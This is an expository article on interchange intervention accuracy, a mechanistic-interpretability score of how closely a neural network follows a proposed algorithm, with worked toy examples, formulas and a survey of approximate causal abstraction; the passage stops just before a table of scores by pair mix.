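# Interchange intervention accuracy: measuring how closely a neural network implements a known algorithm

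## Causal models, neural networks and the swap of internal values

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely a neural network follows a particular algorithm. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. A researcher proposes a short algorithm with named intermediate steps and guesses which part of the network carries out each step. The researcher then runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, and makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm. IIA is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

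Ordinary testing cannot show which algorithm a network implements, because different algorithms can have identical outputs. For example, the rule y = (a and b) or c has three true-or-false inputs. The rule y = (a or c) and (b or c) gives the same answer on all eight possible inputs. The first rule computes one intermediate value, "a and b", while the second computes two, "a or c" and "b or c". Changing an intermediate value can therefore reveal which rule is being used. When c is true, overwriting "a and b" in the first rule doesn't change y, because c alone is enough to make y true. Overwriting "a or c" with false in the second rule makes y false.

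Even very simple tasks have many rival algorithms. Exclusive or (XOR), for example, is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) listed every formula for XOR that uses only "and", "or" and "not", nested at most three deep, and found 56. A network with perfect XOR outputs might follow any of them, or none. Swaps can rule out some algorithms, but they do not always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues used swaps to test two candidates on one small network, and both matched it perfectly.

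### Programs and networks as causal models

Causal models can describe both an algorithm and a network, which we need in order to make "the same" change in each. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of the others. Input variables depend on no other variables, output variables have none that depend on them, and the rest are intermediate. To run the model, one sets the inputs and applies the rules in order until the output has a value.

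A short program is almost a causal model already, since each line that assigns a value to a variable is a rule. The program for (a and b) or c has three input variables, one intermediate variable and one output.

A feed-forward network, in which values pass from layer to layer without loops, is also a causal model. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its neurons hold on a given input. The rule for a neuron is typically to multiply the previous layer's activations by a set of weights, add up the results, and apply a fixed function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes algorithms and networks in parallel in this way. Both compute their values in a definite order, so one can stop either partway, change a value and let the rest of the computation continue.

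The literature calls the algorithm the high-level causal model and the network the low-level one. All of the network's weights are available, so anyone can trace every step from input to output, but a list of millions of multiplications explains very little to a human reader. The algorithm is meant to be a shorter description of the same computation, and we need to test whether that description is accurate.

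### Interventions, swaps and alignments

An intervention forces one or more variables of a causal model to chosen values, as overwriting "a or c" with false did. The rules that normally set those variables no longer apply, and every later rule runs as usual on the forced values.

An algorithm's definition specifies values such as "true" and "false", so it is easy to choose one to force, but nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations in a network stands for "true", if any does. The interchange intervention therefore takes the values from another run of the model. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records the variables of interest, then runs it on a base input with those variables forced to the recorded values and reads off the output. A base input and a source input together make an input pair. The definition also allows several source inputs at once, each supplying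 the values for a different group of variables.

To perform matching swaps in the algorithm and the network, one needs to know which activations go with which variable. This correspondence is the alignment. In its simplest form it gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons. The groups do not overlap, and leftover neurons correspond to nothing in the algorithm. (Later methods learn alignments in which a variable is spread across many neurons at once.)

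Strictly, an alignment also needs a translation from activations to values of the algorithm's variables. Researchers write this translation by hand for inputs and outputs. For intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues run both models on the same input and treat the activations of a group of neurons as the value that the algorithm's variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations in the group but different values of the variable, no consistent translation exists and the alignment is wrong.

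### One swap on the hierarchical equality task

A small task that recurs in this literature is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the correct output is

(w = x) = (y = z).

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does, and false otherwise. In Geiger and colleagues' version, each of the four objects is a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does, and outputs whether the two are equal.

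Let the base input be (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the output is false. Let the source input be (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). The first pair does not match and the second does, so the output is again false. To swap the first-pair variable, we run the algorithm on the base input but set "first pair matches" to false, its value on the source input. The second-pair variable is still false. The two variables now agree, so the output becomes true.

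Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. Two input neurons encode each object, and the first hidden layer has eight neurons. The first four carry the difference between w and x, and the other four carry the difference between y and z. The network has two output neurons, one for true and one for false, and its answer is the one with the larger value. The alignment pairs the first four hidden neurons with the first-pair variable and the other four with the second-pair variable.

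To perform the swap in the network, the experimenter first runs it on the source input and records the values of the first four hidden neurons, which encode that a square differs from a triangle. The experimenter then runs the network on the base input, where those four neurons would normally encode no difference, and replaces their values with the recorded ones. The other four neurons keep their values from the base input. The later layers then compute the output, which is true, as the algorithm's was.

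That pair is one of 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source from the 81 inputs. Swapping both variables at once, with a base and two separate sources, gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues supply code that checks the full set, and the network and algorithm agree every time. This is expected, since the network was wired by hand to follow the algorithm. The swaps become informative with a trained network, because its weights give no hint of whether it follows the algorithm.

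### Why the algorithm supplies the correct answer

Grading a swap requires a correct answer, but no dataset contains one for a run that mixes two inputs. The labels of the base and source inputs can't be used because the correct output may differ from both. In the example, both labels were false and the correct output was true. The algorithm can supply the answer because all of its rules are explicit. Once a value is forced, the rules determine the output, which the network should also produce if the guess about the network is right.

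*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3) the output is 6, and on the source input (4, 5, 6) it is 15. Swapping the intermediate sum replaces 3 with 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the matching swap, that is evidence for the hypothesis. The swap shows that the numbers at one particular place in the network behave as the sum of the first two inputs, whereas getting 12 from the ordinary input (4, 5, 3) shows only that the network can add. In some algorithms, a swap can also create a state that no ordinary input produces. For example, when c is true, no choice of a makes "a or c" false, but a swap can.

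The correct answer after a swap therefore depends on the algorithm under test, so swaps can distinguish algorithms with identical ordinary outputs. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also consider an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, w. Suppose the base input is still (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), but the source is now (triangle, square, triangle, triangle). In the algorithm with the two matching variables, swapping "first pair matches" changes its value to false and the output to true. In the copying algorithm, the swap replaces a triangle with a triangle, so the output stays false. A network's output after the swap can agree with only one of these algorithms. The earlier source input, which began with a square, would not distinguish them, because both algorithms would then output true.

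### Reading a value and using it

Probing is an older way to look for a variable inside a network. A researcher records the network's activations on many inputs and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the variable from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the variable, but probing alone does not show whether the network uses that information.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example, again with addition. Three hidden neurons receive the numbers i, j and k. The first neuron computes i + j, the second computes i + j + k, and the third copies k. The output depends only on the second neuron. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j perfectly, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. In a swap with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), replacing the first neuron's 3 with 9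 leaves the output at 6, whereas that algorithm would give 12.

The same gap appeared in BERT, an early transformer language model, when Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance", so negation reverses the direction of the implication. The researchers' algorithm looks up the relation between the two words that differ and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". The word relation is its only intermediate variable.

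Probes could read that relation at 34 of the 36 places in BERT that they examined. For the swaps, they picked the most promising place after a random trial of all 36 and ran about 7 million, one for every pairing of the dataset's 2,678 examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. The largest had 98 members, less than 4% of the data. By their estimate, if swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Larger groups may exist, since the search was quick and approximate and they ran the full set of swaps at only one place. The swaps show that BERT uses the relation at that place on those 98 examples, which is a very different finding from probes being able to read it nearly everywhere.

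### Activation patching, and where the method came from

Many researchers know the interchange intervention on a network as activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. A typical patching experiment measures how much the output changes, and a large change shows that the patched location matters. IIA also requires the output to match the value predicted by an explicit algorithm. In the addition example, a swap that changed the output from 6 to 13 would count as a large effect in a patching experiment but as a failure under IIA, because the algorithm predicts a different value.

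The 2020 paper described its method as "not yet formally grounded". In 2021, Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts supplied the grounding by connecting swaps to causal abstraction, the relation that holds between an algorithm and a network when corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects. They also set out the procedure that later work follows, which is to state the algorithm, search for an alignment, and test the alignment with swaps. In their case study, on a harder sentence-inference dataset, a BERT model reached 88% accuracy and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%. The swaps showed parts of the target algorithm's structure in BERT and none in the LSTM.

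Neither paper reported IIA itself. The same group introduced the score in 2022. According to an explainer from the Stanford AI Lab, it is useful because a network can be right on every ordinary test input and still disagree with the algorithm when internal values are swapped.

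## How the score is computed

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced IIA as a measure of partial success, because complex networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap. Computing the score takes six steps:

1. Write down the algorithm, choose one of its intermediate variables, and state which of the network's activations go with it.
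2. Draw a base input and a source input.
3. Swap the variable's source value into the algorithm's run on the base, and keep the output.
4. Do the same in the network, using the matching activations.
5. Translate the network's output into the algorithm's terms.
6. Give the pair a 1 if the two outputs agree and a 0 if they don't. Repeat with other pairs and take the average.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, applies this to language models doing two-digit addition. The algorithm under test has a variable for whether to carry a one. On the base input 17 + 25, the last digits add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. On the source input 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Forcing the carry to 0 in the base run makes the algorithm output 32, and the pair scores 1 if the language model also outputs 32 after the matching swap.

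Step 5 is needed because a network's raw output is a list of numbers, called logits, one for each possible answer. The usual translation picks the answer with the largest logit.

Step 3 doesn't involve the network, so researchers can work out all the expected answers in advance. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that these answers are all the algorithm contributes to the score. The network contributes only its final output. Suppose an algorithm computes X, then Y from X, then the answer from Y. After researchers swap X, IIA checks the network's answer but not whether the activations matched to Y changed as the algorithm requires. This is why, according to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), even a perfect score does not certify causal abstraction in the general sense.

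### The formula

Let n be the number of possible inputs. There are n² ordered pairs, since putting a value from s into a run on b is a different experiment from the reverse. For a single variable X,

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ match(b, s), summed over every base b and every source s,

where match(b, s) is 1 if κ(N(b, X ← s)) = A(b, X ← s), and 0 otherwise. Here A(b, X ← s) is the algorithm's output on b when X has the value it takes on s, N(b, X ← s) is the network's output after the matching swap, and κ is the translation from step 5. This version tests one variable at a time.

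Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the version for several variables. Each of the k variables X₁, …, Xₖ gets its own source input, and all the swaps happen in the same run:

IIA = (1/nᵏ⁺¹) × Σ match(b, s₁, …, sₖ), summed over every base and every choice of k sources.

These sums quickly become too large to compute. The addition task in *MIB* has 34,400 training examples, which would make more than a billion pairs for one variable. The 2022 paper often used a random sample of pairs instead. *MIB* fixes the source inputs for each base input in advance, so that every method is tested on the same pairs. The most general definition, from Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction*, replaces the plain average with one weighted by any chosen probability distribution over swaps.

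### A network that fails one swap in sixteen

The 2023 paper has an example small enough to score by hand. The task is logical "and", with two inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second input in another, and outputs True if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.940·x1 − 0.342·x2

h2 = 0.342·x1 + 0.940·x2

It outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. (The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The sums below use the unrounded values.)

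| Input | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | False |
| (0, 1) | −0.342 | 0.940 | 0.598 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.940 | 0.342 | 1.282 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.598 | 1.282 | 1.879 | True |

All four outputs are correct, so the network's ordinary accuracy is 100%. We align the variable "first input" with h1. A swap takes h1 from the source and keeps h2 from the base. In the algorithm, the same swap takes the first input from the source and the second from the base. The next table gives the new value of h1 + h2 for each of the 16 pairs, followed by the network's output and then the algorithm's (T for True, F for False).

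| | Source (0, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0.000 F/F | −0.342 F/F | 0.940 F/F | 0.598 F/F |
| Base (0, 1) | 0.940 F/F | 0.598 F/F | 1.879 T/T | **1.537 F/T** |
| Base (1, 0) | 0.342 F/F | 0.000 F/F | 1.282 F/F | 0.940 F/F |
| Base (1, 1) | 1.282 F/F | 0.940 F/F | 2.221 T/T | 1.879 T/T |

The outputs agree on 15 of the 16 pairs, so IIA is 93.75%. The one failure comes from putting the value h1 takes on input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The algorithm then has two true values and outputs True, but the network's total is only 1.537, so it outputs False.

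The swap fails because h1 depends on the second input as well as the first. When the second input is 1, h1 is lower by 0.342. In an ordinary run on (1, 1), h2 makes up the difference because it is higher by the same amount. The swap keeps the lower h1 but takes h2 from a run in which the first input was 0, so nothing makes up the difference. The failure counts against this alignment, but a different one may do better. Geiger and colleagues remove the failure by rotating the two hidden values before the swap.

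### Swapping an input with itself

On the diagonal of the table, from top left to bottom right, the base and the source are the same input. These swaps replace h1 with the value it already has, so the totals are the ones from the ordinary runs. The same holds for any network and any alignment of this kind. If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* notes. ("Accuracy" here means agreement with the algorithm, which is the same as being correct if the algorithm solves the task.)

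Researchers can easily check their code by swapping inputs with themselves, which should reproduce the network's known accuracy. IIA therefore adds information to an ordinary test only through pairs of different inputs.

### One variable at a time, or all together

The 2022 paper uses a different "and" network, with h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2. It outputs True if h1 + h2 exceeds 1. Ordinary accuracy is again 100%, but Geiger and colleagues report an IIA of 81.25%. They count the 16 pairs once for each of the two variables, which makes 32 swaps, and six of these fail. In all six, the algorithm outputs True and the network outputs False. The network's sums fall just short of the threshold, at 0.95 in two swaps and exactly 1.00 in the other four. A single training update that slightly changed the weights raised the IIA to 100%.

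The 81.25% is an average over the two variables. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), which presents a method for finding alignments, also reports an average over variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the swap succeeds for every variable. Under this stricter rule, the 2022 network would score 62.5% (10 of 16 pairs), because its six failures fall on six different pairs.

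The same scoring methods apply to the 2023 network. Its second variable, aligned with h2, also fails on one pair, with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1).

| Scoring rule | 2022 network | 2023 network |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the two variables | 81.25% | 93.75% |
| A pair succeeds only if both variables' swaps succeed | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Both variables swapped in the same run, with separate sources | 81.25% | 93.75% |

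The gap between the average and the strict score can grow with the number of variables. The strict score is never higher than the lowest score of any single variable, and it can be much lower if the variables fail on different pairs. If ten variables each score 95%, the average is 95%, but the strict score could be as low as 50%.

Researchers who test many layers of a network also have to decide how to combine the results. *MIB* reports both the mean over layers and the score at the best layer, which can differ greatly. In its multiple-choice task, one baseline swaps the whole activation vector at a chosen position in the text. In the small language model Qwen-2.5, this baseline's score for the variable that holds the answer is 35% on average across layers and 99% at the best layer.

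### Which inputs to keep

A network that gets the base input wrong without a swap will often disagree with the algorithm after a swap too. Li and colleagues therefore keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failures reflect problems with the proposed explanation rather than the network's poor skill at the task. *MIB* likewise drops any example where the network gets the base or any source input wrong.

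This can remove a lot of data. The language model Gemma-2 2B answers only 65% of *MIB*'s addition questions correctly. If it were equally accurate on the source inputs, and its errors on the two inputs in each pair were unrelated, about 42% of pairs would remain.

The 2022 paper includes a more extreme case. Each input shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. After standard training, an image network was right on 99.1% of the training images but on none of the test images, which had digits in positions that the training set left out. Its IIA was 88.8% on the training images and 20.6% on the test images. If the researchers had dropped the inputs that the network got wrong, they would have had no test images left to score. A filtered score describes the network only on inputs it gets right, so researchers should report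 the share of inputs kept alongside the score.

### What counts as agreement

For a language model, agreement usually means producing the same token (a word or piece of a word) as the algorithm. *PLOT* compares the expected token with the token that has the highest logit after the swap. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on *MIB*, also requires the same output token or tokens. Longer outputs make the test harder. In one 2022 experiment, a network had to produce a sequence of moves through a grid, and a swap succeeded only if the whole sequence matched.

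An exact match ignores how far an output is from the threshold. In the 2023 network, 1.879 and 2.221 both count as True, although the first exceeds the threshold of 1.8 by only 0.08. If we lower the threshold to 1.5 and change nothing else, the network still computes "and" correctly, but the failed swap, at 1.537, now succeeds and IIA rises to 100%. The neuron h1 still mixes the two inputs as much as before, but the mixing is no longer large enough to change an answer.

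Graded measures compare the numbers that determine the answers. *MIB* uses one for a task in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The algorithm predicts the difference between the logits of the two names. Two such numbers are very unlikely to match exactly, so the benchmark reports the mean squared error, which is better when lower and cannot be compared with a percentage. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns which directions in the activations to swap, has an error of 2.08 for the variable that holds the subject's name, compared with 2.82 for swapping the whole vector.

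Under some conditions, a graded measure does guarantee a minimum IIA. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves such a result for the case where a reduced version of the network takes the place of the algorithm, so that both models have logits. Let D be the average squared distance between their logits after a swap, and suppose the original network's top answer always leads the runner-up by at least γ. Then

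IIA ≥ 1 − 4D/γ².

The top answer can change only if some logit differs by at least half the lead, and such differences are rare when D is small. If D is 0.05 and the lead is always at least 2, IIA must be at least 95%. With the same D but a lead that can be as small as 0.4, the lower bound on IIA falls below zero and is uninformative.

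## What a score below 100% means in the theory of approximate abstraction

Causal abstraction requires a network to agree with the algorithm on every swap. The "and" network that scored 93.75% fails this definition because it agreed on only 15 of 16 swaps. Researchers have relaxed the definition in several ways to measure how close a network comes, and IIA is one of these relaxed versions.

### The exact condition

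Suppose we intervene on a network and want to know what this means for the algorithm. We can run the network with the intervention in place and translate the resulting activations into the algorithm's terms. We can also translate the intervention first and carry it out in the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if both routes always give the same result:

τ(Nᵢ) = A_ω(i), for every intervention i that has a translation.

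Here Nᵢ stands for all the values in the network after intervention i, τ translates those values, ω translates the intervention, and A_ω(i) stands for all the values in the algorithm after the translated intervention. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues translate an intervention only if it sets every neuron in a variable's group. Setting only some of a group's neurons has no counterpart in the algorithm, so the condition doesn't apply to such an intervention.

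In the failed swap of the "and" network, the two routes give different outputs. Forcing h1 to its value from the source (1, 1) makes the network output False. Translating that value into the algorithm's terms gives "the first input is 1", and forcing this in the algorithm makes it output True.

Trained networks rarely pass this test. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs on ordinary inputs, and a network can produce those even if its internal values mix two variables slightly, as h1 does. The condition also has to hold for every swap, and even a small task has thousands.

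Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level descriptions in other sciences have the same problem. The ideal gas law is extremely useful even though real gases don't obey it exactly. Their main example is a climate model that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to a handful of states, including one that corresponds to El Niño. The reduced model predicts only approximately how wind affects temperature. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) attribute this partly to abstraction itself, which makes a description smaller by ignoring minor differences and so usually loses some information.

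### Three choices that turn the condition into a score

The graded definition in *Causal Abstraction* keeps both routes and measures how well their results match. It leaves three things for the researcher to choose:

- a function, Sim, that compares the two results of one intervention and returns a number
- a probability distribution, P, that says how often each intervention comes up
- a statistic, S, such as the mean or the maximum, that summarises all the numbers in one

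The score is then

S of Sim(τ(Nᵢ), A_ω(i)), with i drawn from P.

IIA is the case where Sim is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 otherwise, P covers only interchange interventions, and S is the mean. If P makes every interchange intervention equally likely, this mean is the share of interventions for which the outputs match, which is the formula from the previous section.

An IIA of 93.75% means that a swap drawn from P has a 93.75% chance of producing matching outputs. It does not mean that the network follows the algorithm on 93.75% of its inputs, because each swap involves at least two inputs and the same input can be part of both successful and failed swaps.

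Other choices lead to other known measures. LIME, for example, explains a network's prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. Geiger and colleagues show that LIME's measure of fit is the same formula with a different P, which changes only the inputs, not internal values. Two networks with identical outputs therefore get identical LIME scores even if they work differently inside. The formula tests a network's internal steps only if P includes changes to internal values, as IIA's P does by swapping them.

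Geiger and colleagues leave the choices open because different uses need different measures. Someone concerned with safety, for example, might need a perfect match on certain inputs and care less about the rest.

### Adding numbers rounded down to tens

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the choices with two models of addition. The detailed model adds any two whole numbers. The simplified model, which represents the algorithm, adds only multiples of ten. To translate a number, we round it down to the nearest multiple of ten.

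For 27 + 18, the detailed model gives 45, which rounds down to 40. If we round the inputs first, the simplified model adds 20 and 10 and gets 30, which misses the carry from 7 + 8. With 21 + 18 there is no carry, so both methods give 30.

Only the last digits matter, and we can treat all 100 combinations of them as equally likely. If the first number ends in d, then d of the ten endings for the second number produce a carry. Summing over d from 0 to 9 gives 45 combinations, so the simplified model loses a carry with probability 0.45. The error is 10 in those cases and 0 in the rest.

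If Sim is the size of the error and S is the mean, the score is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, the figure that Geiger and colleagues give. If S is the maximum, the score is 10. If Sim only records whether the two results are the same, the mean is 55%. (Strictly, this 55% is ordinary agreement and not IIA, because the example changes only the inputs. The same arithmetic would apply to swaps.)

These numbers suit different questions, and none is more correct than the others. An error of 10 matters a lot when the sums are below 50 and hardly at all when they are in the millions, but the 55% would be the same in both cases.

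Changing P can move the score from 100% to 0%. If both numbers always end in a digit from 0 to 4, there is never a carry and the two models always agree. If both always end in a digit from 5 to 9, there is always a carry and the models never agree.

### The average and the worst case

Beckers and colleagues start with a definition based on the maximum distance between the results of the two routes. An algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if that distance is at most α for every intervention and input. When α is zero, this is the exact condition. In the rounding example, α is 10.

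This definition doesn't work well with IIA's yes-or-no comparison. If the distance is 0 for matching outputs and 1 for different ones, a single failure makes the maximum 1, so a network that fails one swap in a million gets the same result as one that fails them all. The maximum is informative only if the distance distinguishes small errors from large ones.

Beckers and colleagues also offer versions that combine averages with maximums, because a worst case can be extremely unlikely. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F, but no ordinary heater does this. They therefore weight each detailed way of carrying out an intervention by how likely it is. The source inputs play a similar role in IIA. Many activation patterns might represent "the first pair doesn't match", and the swaps use the patterns that actual inputs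 produce.

We can apply these versions to the 16 swaps of h1 in the "and" network, counting each mismatch as an error of 1 and treating all inputs as equally likely.

| How the 16 swaps are combined | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Average over every base and every source | 6.25% |
| Average for each value of the variable, then take the worse value | 12.5% |
| Average for each source, then take the worst source | 25% |
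| Take the worst single swap | 100% |

The first row is 100% minus the IIA. The only failed swap uses the source (1, 1), which appears in four swaps, so its failure rate is one in four. The sources (1, 0) and (1, 1) both set the variable to 1 and together appear in eight swaps, so the failure rate for that value is one in eight. All four rows describe the same network and alignment.

Another version, for people who can tolerate small errors but not serious ones, reports the probability of an error of at least some size β. The rounding example scores 45% with β = 10 and zero with β = 11.

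The main advantage of the mean is that it can be estimated reasonably well from a random sample of swaps. The largest error in a sample can only understate the true maximum, because the sample may not include the worst swap. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* prefers the mean for its own measure for this reason. However, there can be many failures even when the mean is high. A score of 99.9% on a million swaps means that a thousand failed, and the score alone doesn't show whether those failures are scattered or all involve the same kind of input.

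### Models with randomness

IIA compares individual runs, but some of the theory concerns models with random variables, where an intervention produces a probability distribution over results. Rischel proposed an error measure for this setting in 2020. For each intervention, it compares the distributions that the two routes produce, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions with no overlap. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) builds on this and takes the largest divergence over all interventions as the overall error.

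The network and the algorithm can have the same output distribution even when they disagree on individual inputs. Suppose we force the same value into both and run them on many random base inputs. The network might output True on one half of the inputs and the algorithm on the other half. Both output True 50% of the time, so the error is zero. But they disagree on every input, so IIA is 0%. IIA is the stricter test here because it compares the two outputs on each base input.

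Errors can build up when someone simplifies a network in stages, first to a detailed algorithm and then to a shorter one. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, studied how bounds on the error behave when abstractions are combined in this way.

Felekis and colleagues address a different weakness. An error measured under one distribution of the random variables may not hold under another. They take the worst case over all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one, while still averaging over interventions. With a distance of zero, only the observed distribution counts, as in earlier methods. Requiring consistency under every possible distribution would give a stronger guarantee, but nobody could collect the data to learn such an abstraction. Their method assumes linear translations and noise that is added to each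 variable, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. The same idea would make sense for IIA, where one could report the lowest score over a range of plausible input distributions.

### Values that no input produces

IIA tests only internal values that some input produces. In the "and" network, h1 could be any number, but the swaps only set it to values it takes on the four inputs. They don't test what the network would do if h1 were 0.75, which none of those inputs produces.

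The definition of IIA excludes activation patterns that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues translate activations by matching the values that the two models take on the same input, so a pattern that never occurs has no matching value and its translation is undefined.

The restriction also makes IIA usable because, as Chang and colleagues note, a swap specifies which activations to change and how, without requiring a general map from activations to the algorithm's values. Nobody has such a map for a trained network.

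*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes interchange interventions as weaker than interventions that can set a variable to any value. Its mathematical framework covers both kinds and treats abstraction based on interchange interventions as a separate notion. Perfect agreement under interchange interventions therefore covers a smaller set of interventions.

Values that never occur may not matter to someone describing how a network handles ordinary inputs, but they should matter to someone who plans to control the network by writing in new values, which may be unlike any the swaps tested. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive swaps, in which the source run has itself undergone a swap. These can supply values that no ordinary input produces, but the translation is still undefined for them.

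### Variables other than the output

The exact condition compares all of the algorithm's variables, whereas IIA compares only outputs. This makes no difference for hierarchical equality because neither of its two intermediate variables depends on the other, so swapping one leaves only the output to check. It matters when one intermediate variable depends on another.

Consider an algorithm that adds four numbers a, b, c and d in order. It computes S = a + b, then T = S + c, then the answer T + d. Now take a network with three hidden neurons, each computed directly from the inputs:

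n1 = a + b, n2 = a + b + c, n3 = a + b

Its output is n1 + n2 − n3 + d, which always equals the correct sum. We align S with n1 and T with n2, and leave n3 unmatched.

On the base (1, 2, 3, 4), S is 3, T is 6 and the answer is 10. On the source (5, 5, 1, 1), S is 10 and T is 11. If we swap S, the algorithm outputs 10 + 3 + 4 = 17, and the network outputs 10 + 6 − 3 + 4 = 17. If we swap T, both output 15. The outputs also match for every other pair, so both variables have an IIA of 100%. However, when we swapped S, T should have changed from 6 to 13, but n2 stayed at 6 because the network never computes T from S.

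The problem appears only when both variables are swapped at once. The algorithm then outputs 11 + 4 = 15, because forcing T makes S irrelevant, while the network outputs 10 + 11 − 3 + 4 = 22.

Recent papers draw opposite conclusions from the fact that IIA depends only on outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* concludes that the researcher no longer needs to write the algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four answer labels and specifies that a swap should change the network's choice to the option in the same position as the source's choice. On the *MIB* benchmark, this method performs as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. Researchers can't use it to make claims about how the network gets from one intermediate variable to the next, but IIA on single-variable swaps could not have supported such claims anyway.

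*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* argues for a broader measure, causal abstraction error, which can compare any set of the algorithm's variables, including intermediate ones. It also adds noise to unmatched parts of the system, such as n3 in the example, and counts any resulting change in the translated output as an error. The measure needs a full translation between the two models. The researchers could write one by hand for their simulated systems, but there usually isn't one for a trained network.

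They compared the measures on six small models with planted faults. The causal abstraction error detected the faults in all six models, and IIA detected them in two. One of those two had a fault involving unreachable intermediate states, so IIA can sometimes detect such a fault even though it only uses values that occur. Of the four faults that IIA missed, two were detected only by measures that disturb the unmatched variables.

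Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter condition, under which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to its own part of the network. The four-number network fails this condition because no part of the network computes n2 from n1.

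## How the choice of input pairs changes the score

The "and" network scores 93.75% when all 16 input pairs count equally. With the same alignment, it would score 0% if we tested only the pair that fails and 100% if we left that pair out. A language model has too many possible input pairs to test them all, so researchers have to choose which ones to test, and this choice can affect the score as much as the network does.

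### Pairs that should change the output, and pairs that should not

A useful way to sort pairs is by whether the swap changes the algorithm's output. Sorting them requires only the algorithm, so researchers can do it before they run the network. (Sorting inputs by whether their swaps succeeded is a separate technique, which comes after scoring.)

In the "and" example, swapping the first input changes the algorithm's answer only if the base's second input is 1 and the two first inputs differ. This happens in 4 pairs, and in the other 12 the output should stay the same.

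We can see what each group tests by comparing the swap of h1 with two trivial swaps. If we swap nothing, the network gives its ordinary answer to the base, and if we swap the whole hidden layer, it gives its ordinary answer to the source. We can make both swaps without knowing where the network stores the first input.

| | 4 pairs that should change | 12 pairs that should not | All 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
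| Swap h1 | 3 | 12 | 15 (93.75%) |
| Swap nothing | 0 | 12 | 12 (75%) |
| Swap the whole layer | 3 | 9 | 12 (75%) |

Both trivial swaps score 75% without locating anything, but they fail on different pairs. The swap that does nothing fails on all four pairs where the output should change. The whole-layer swap gets three of those four right, as many as h1 does, so its score on them doesn't distinguish it from h1. It also copies the second input, which causes errors mostly on pairs where the output should stay the same. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 1), for example, the algorithm combines a first input of 1 with a second input of 0 and outputs False. The network outputs True because it now has both values from the source.

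We can write the overall score in terms of the two groups. Let p be the share of pairs that should change, C the success rate on those pairs, and K the success rate on the rest. Then

IIA = p × C + (1 − p) × K.

For h1, C is 75% and K is 100%. If we keep these rates and vary only the mix of pairs, we get these scores.

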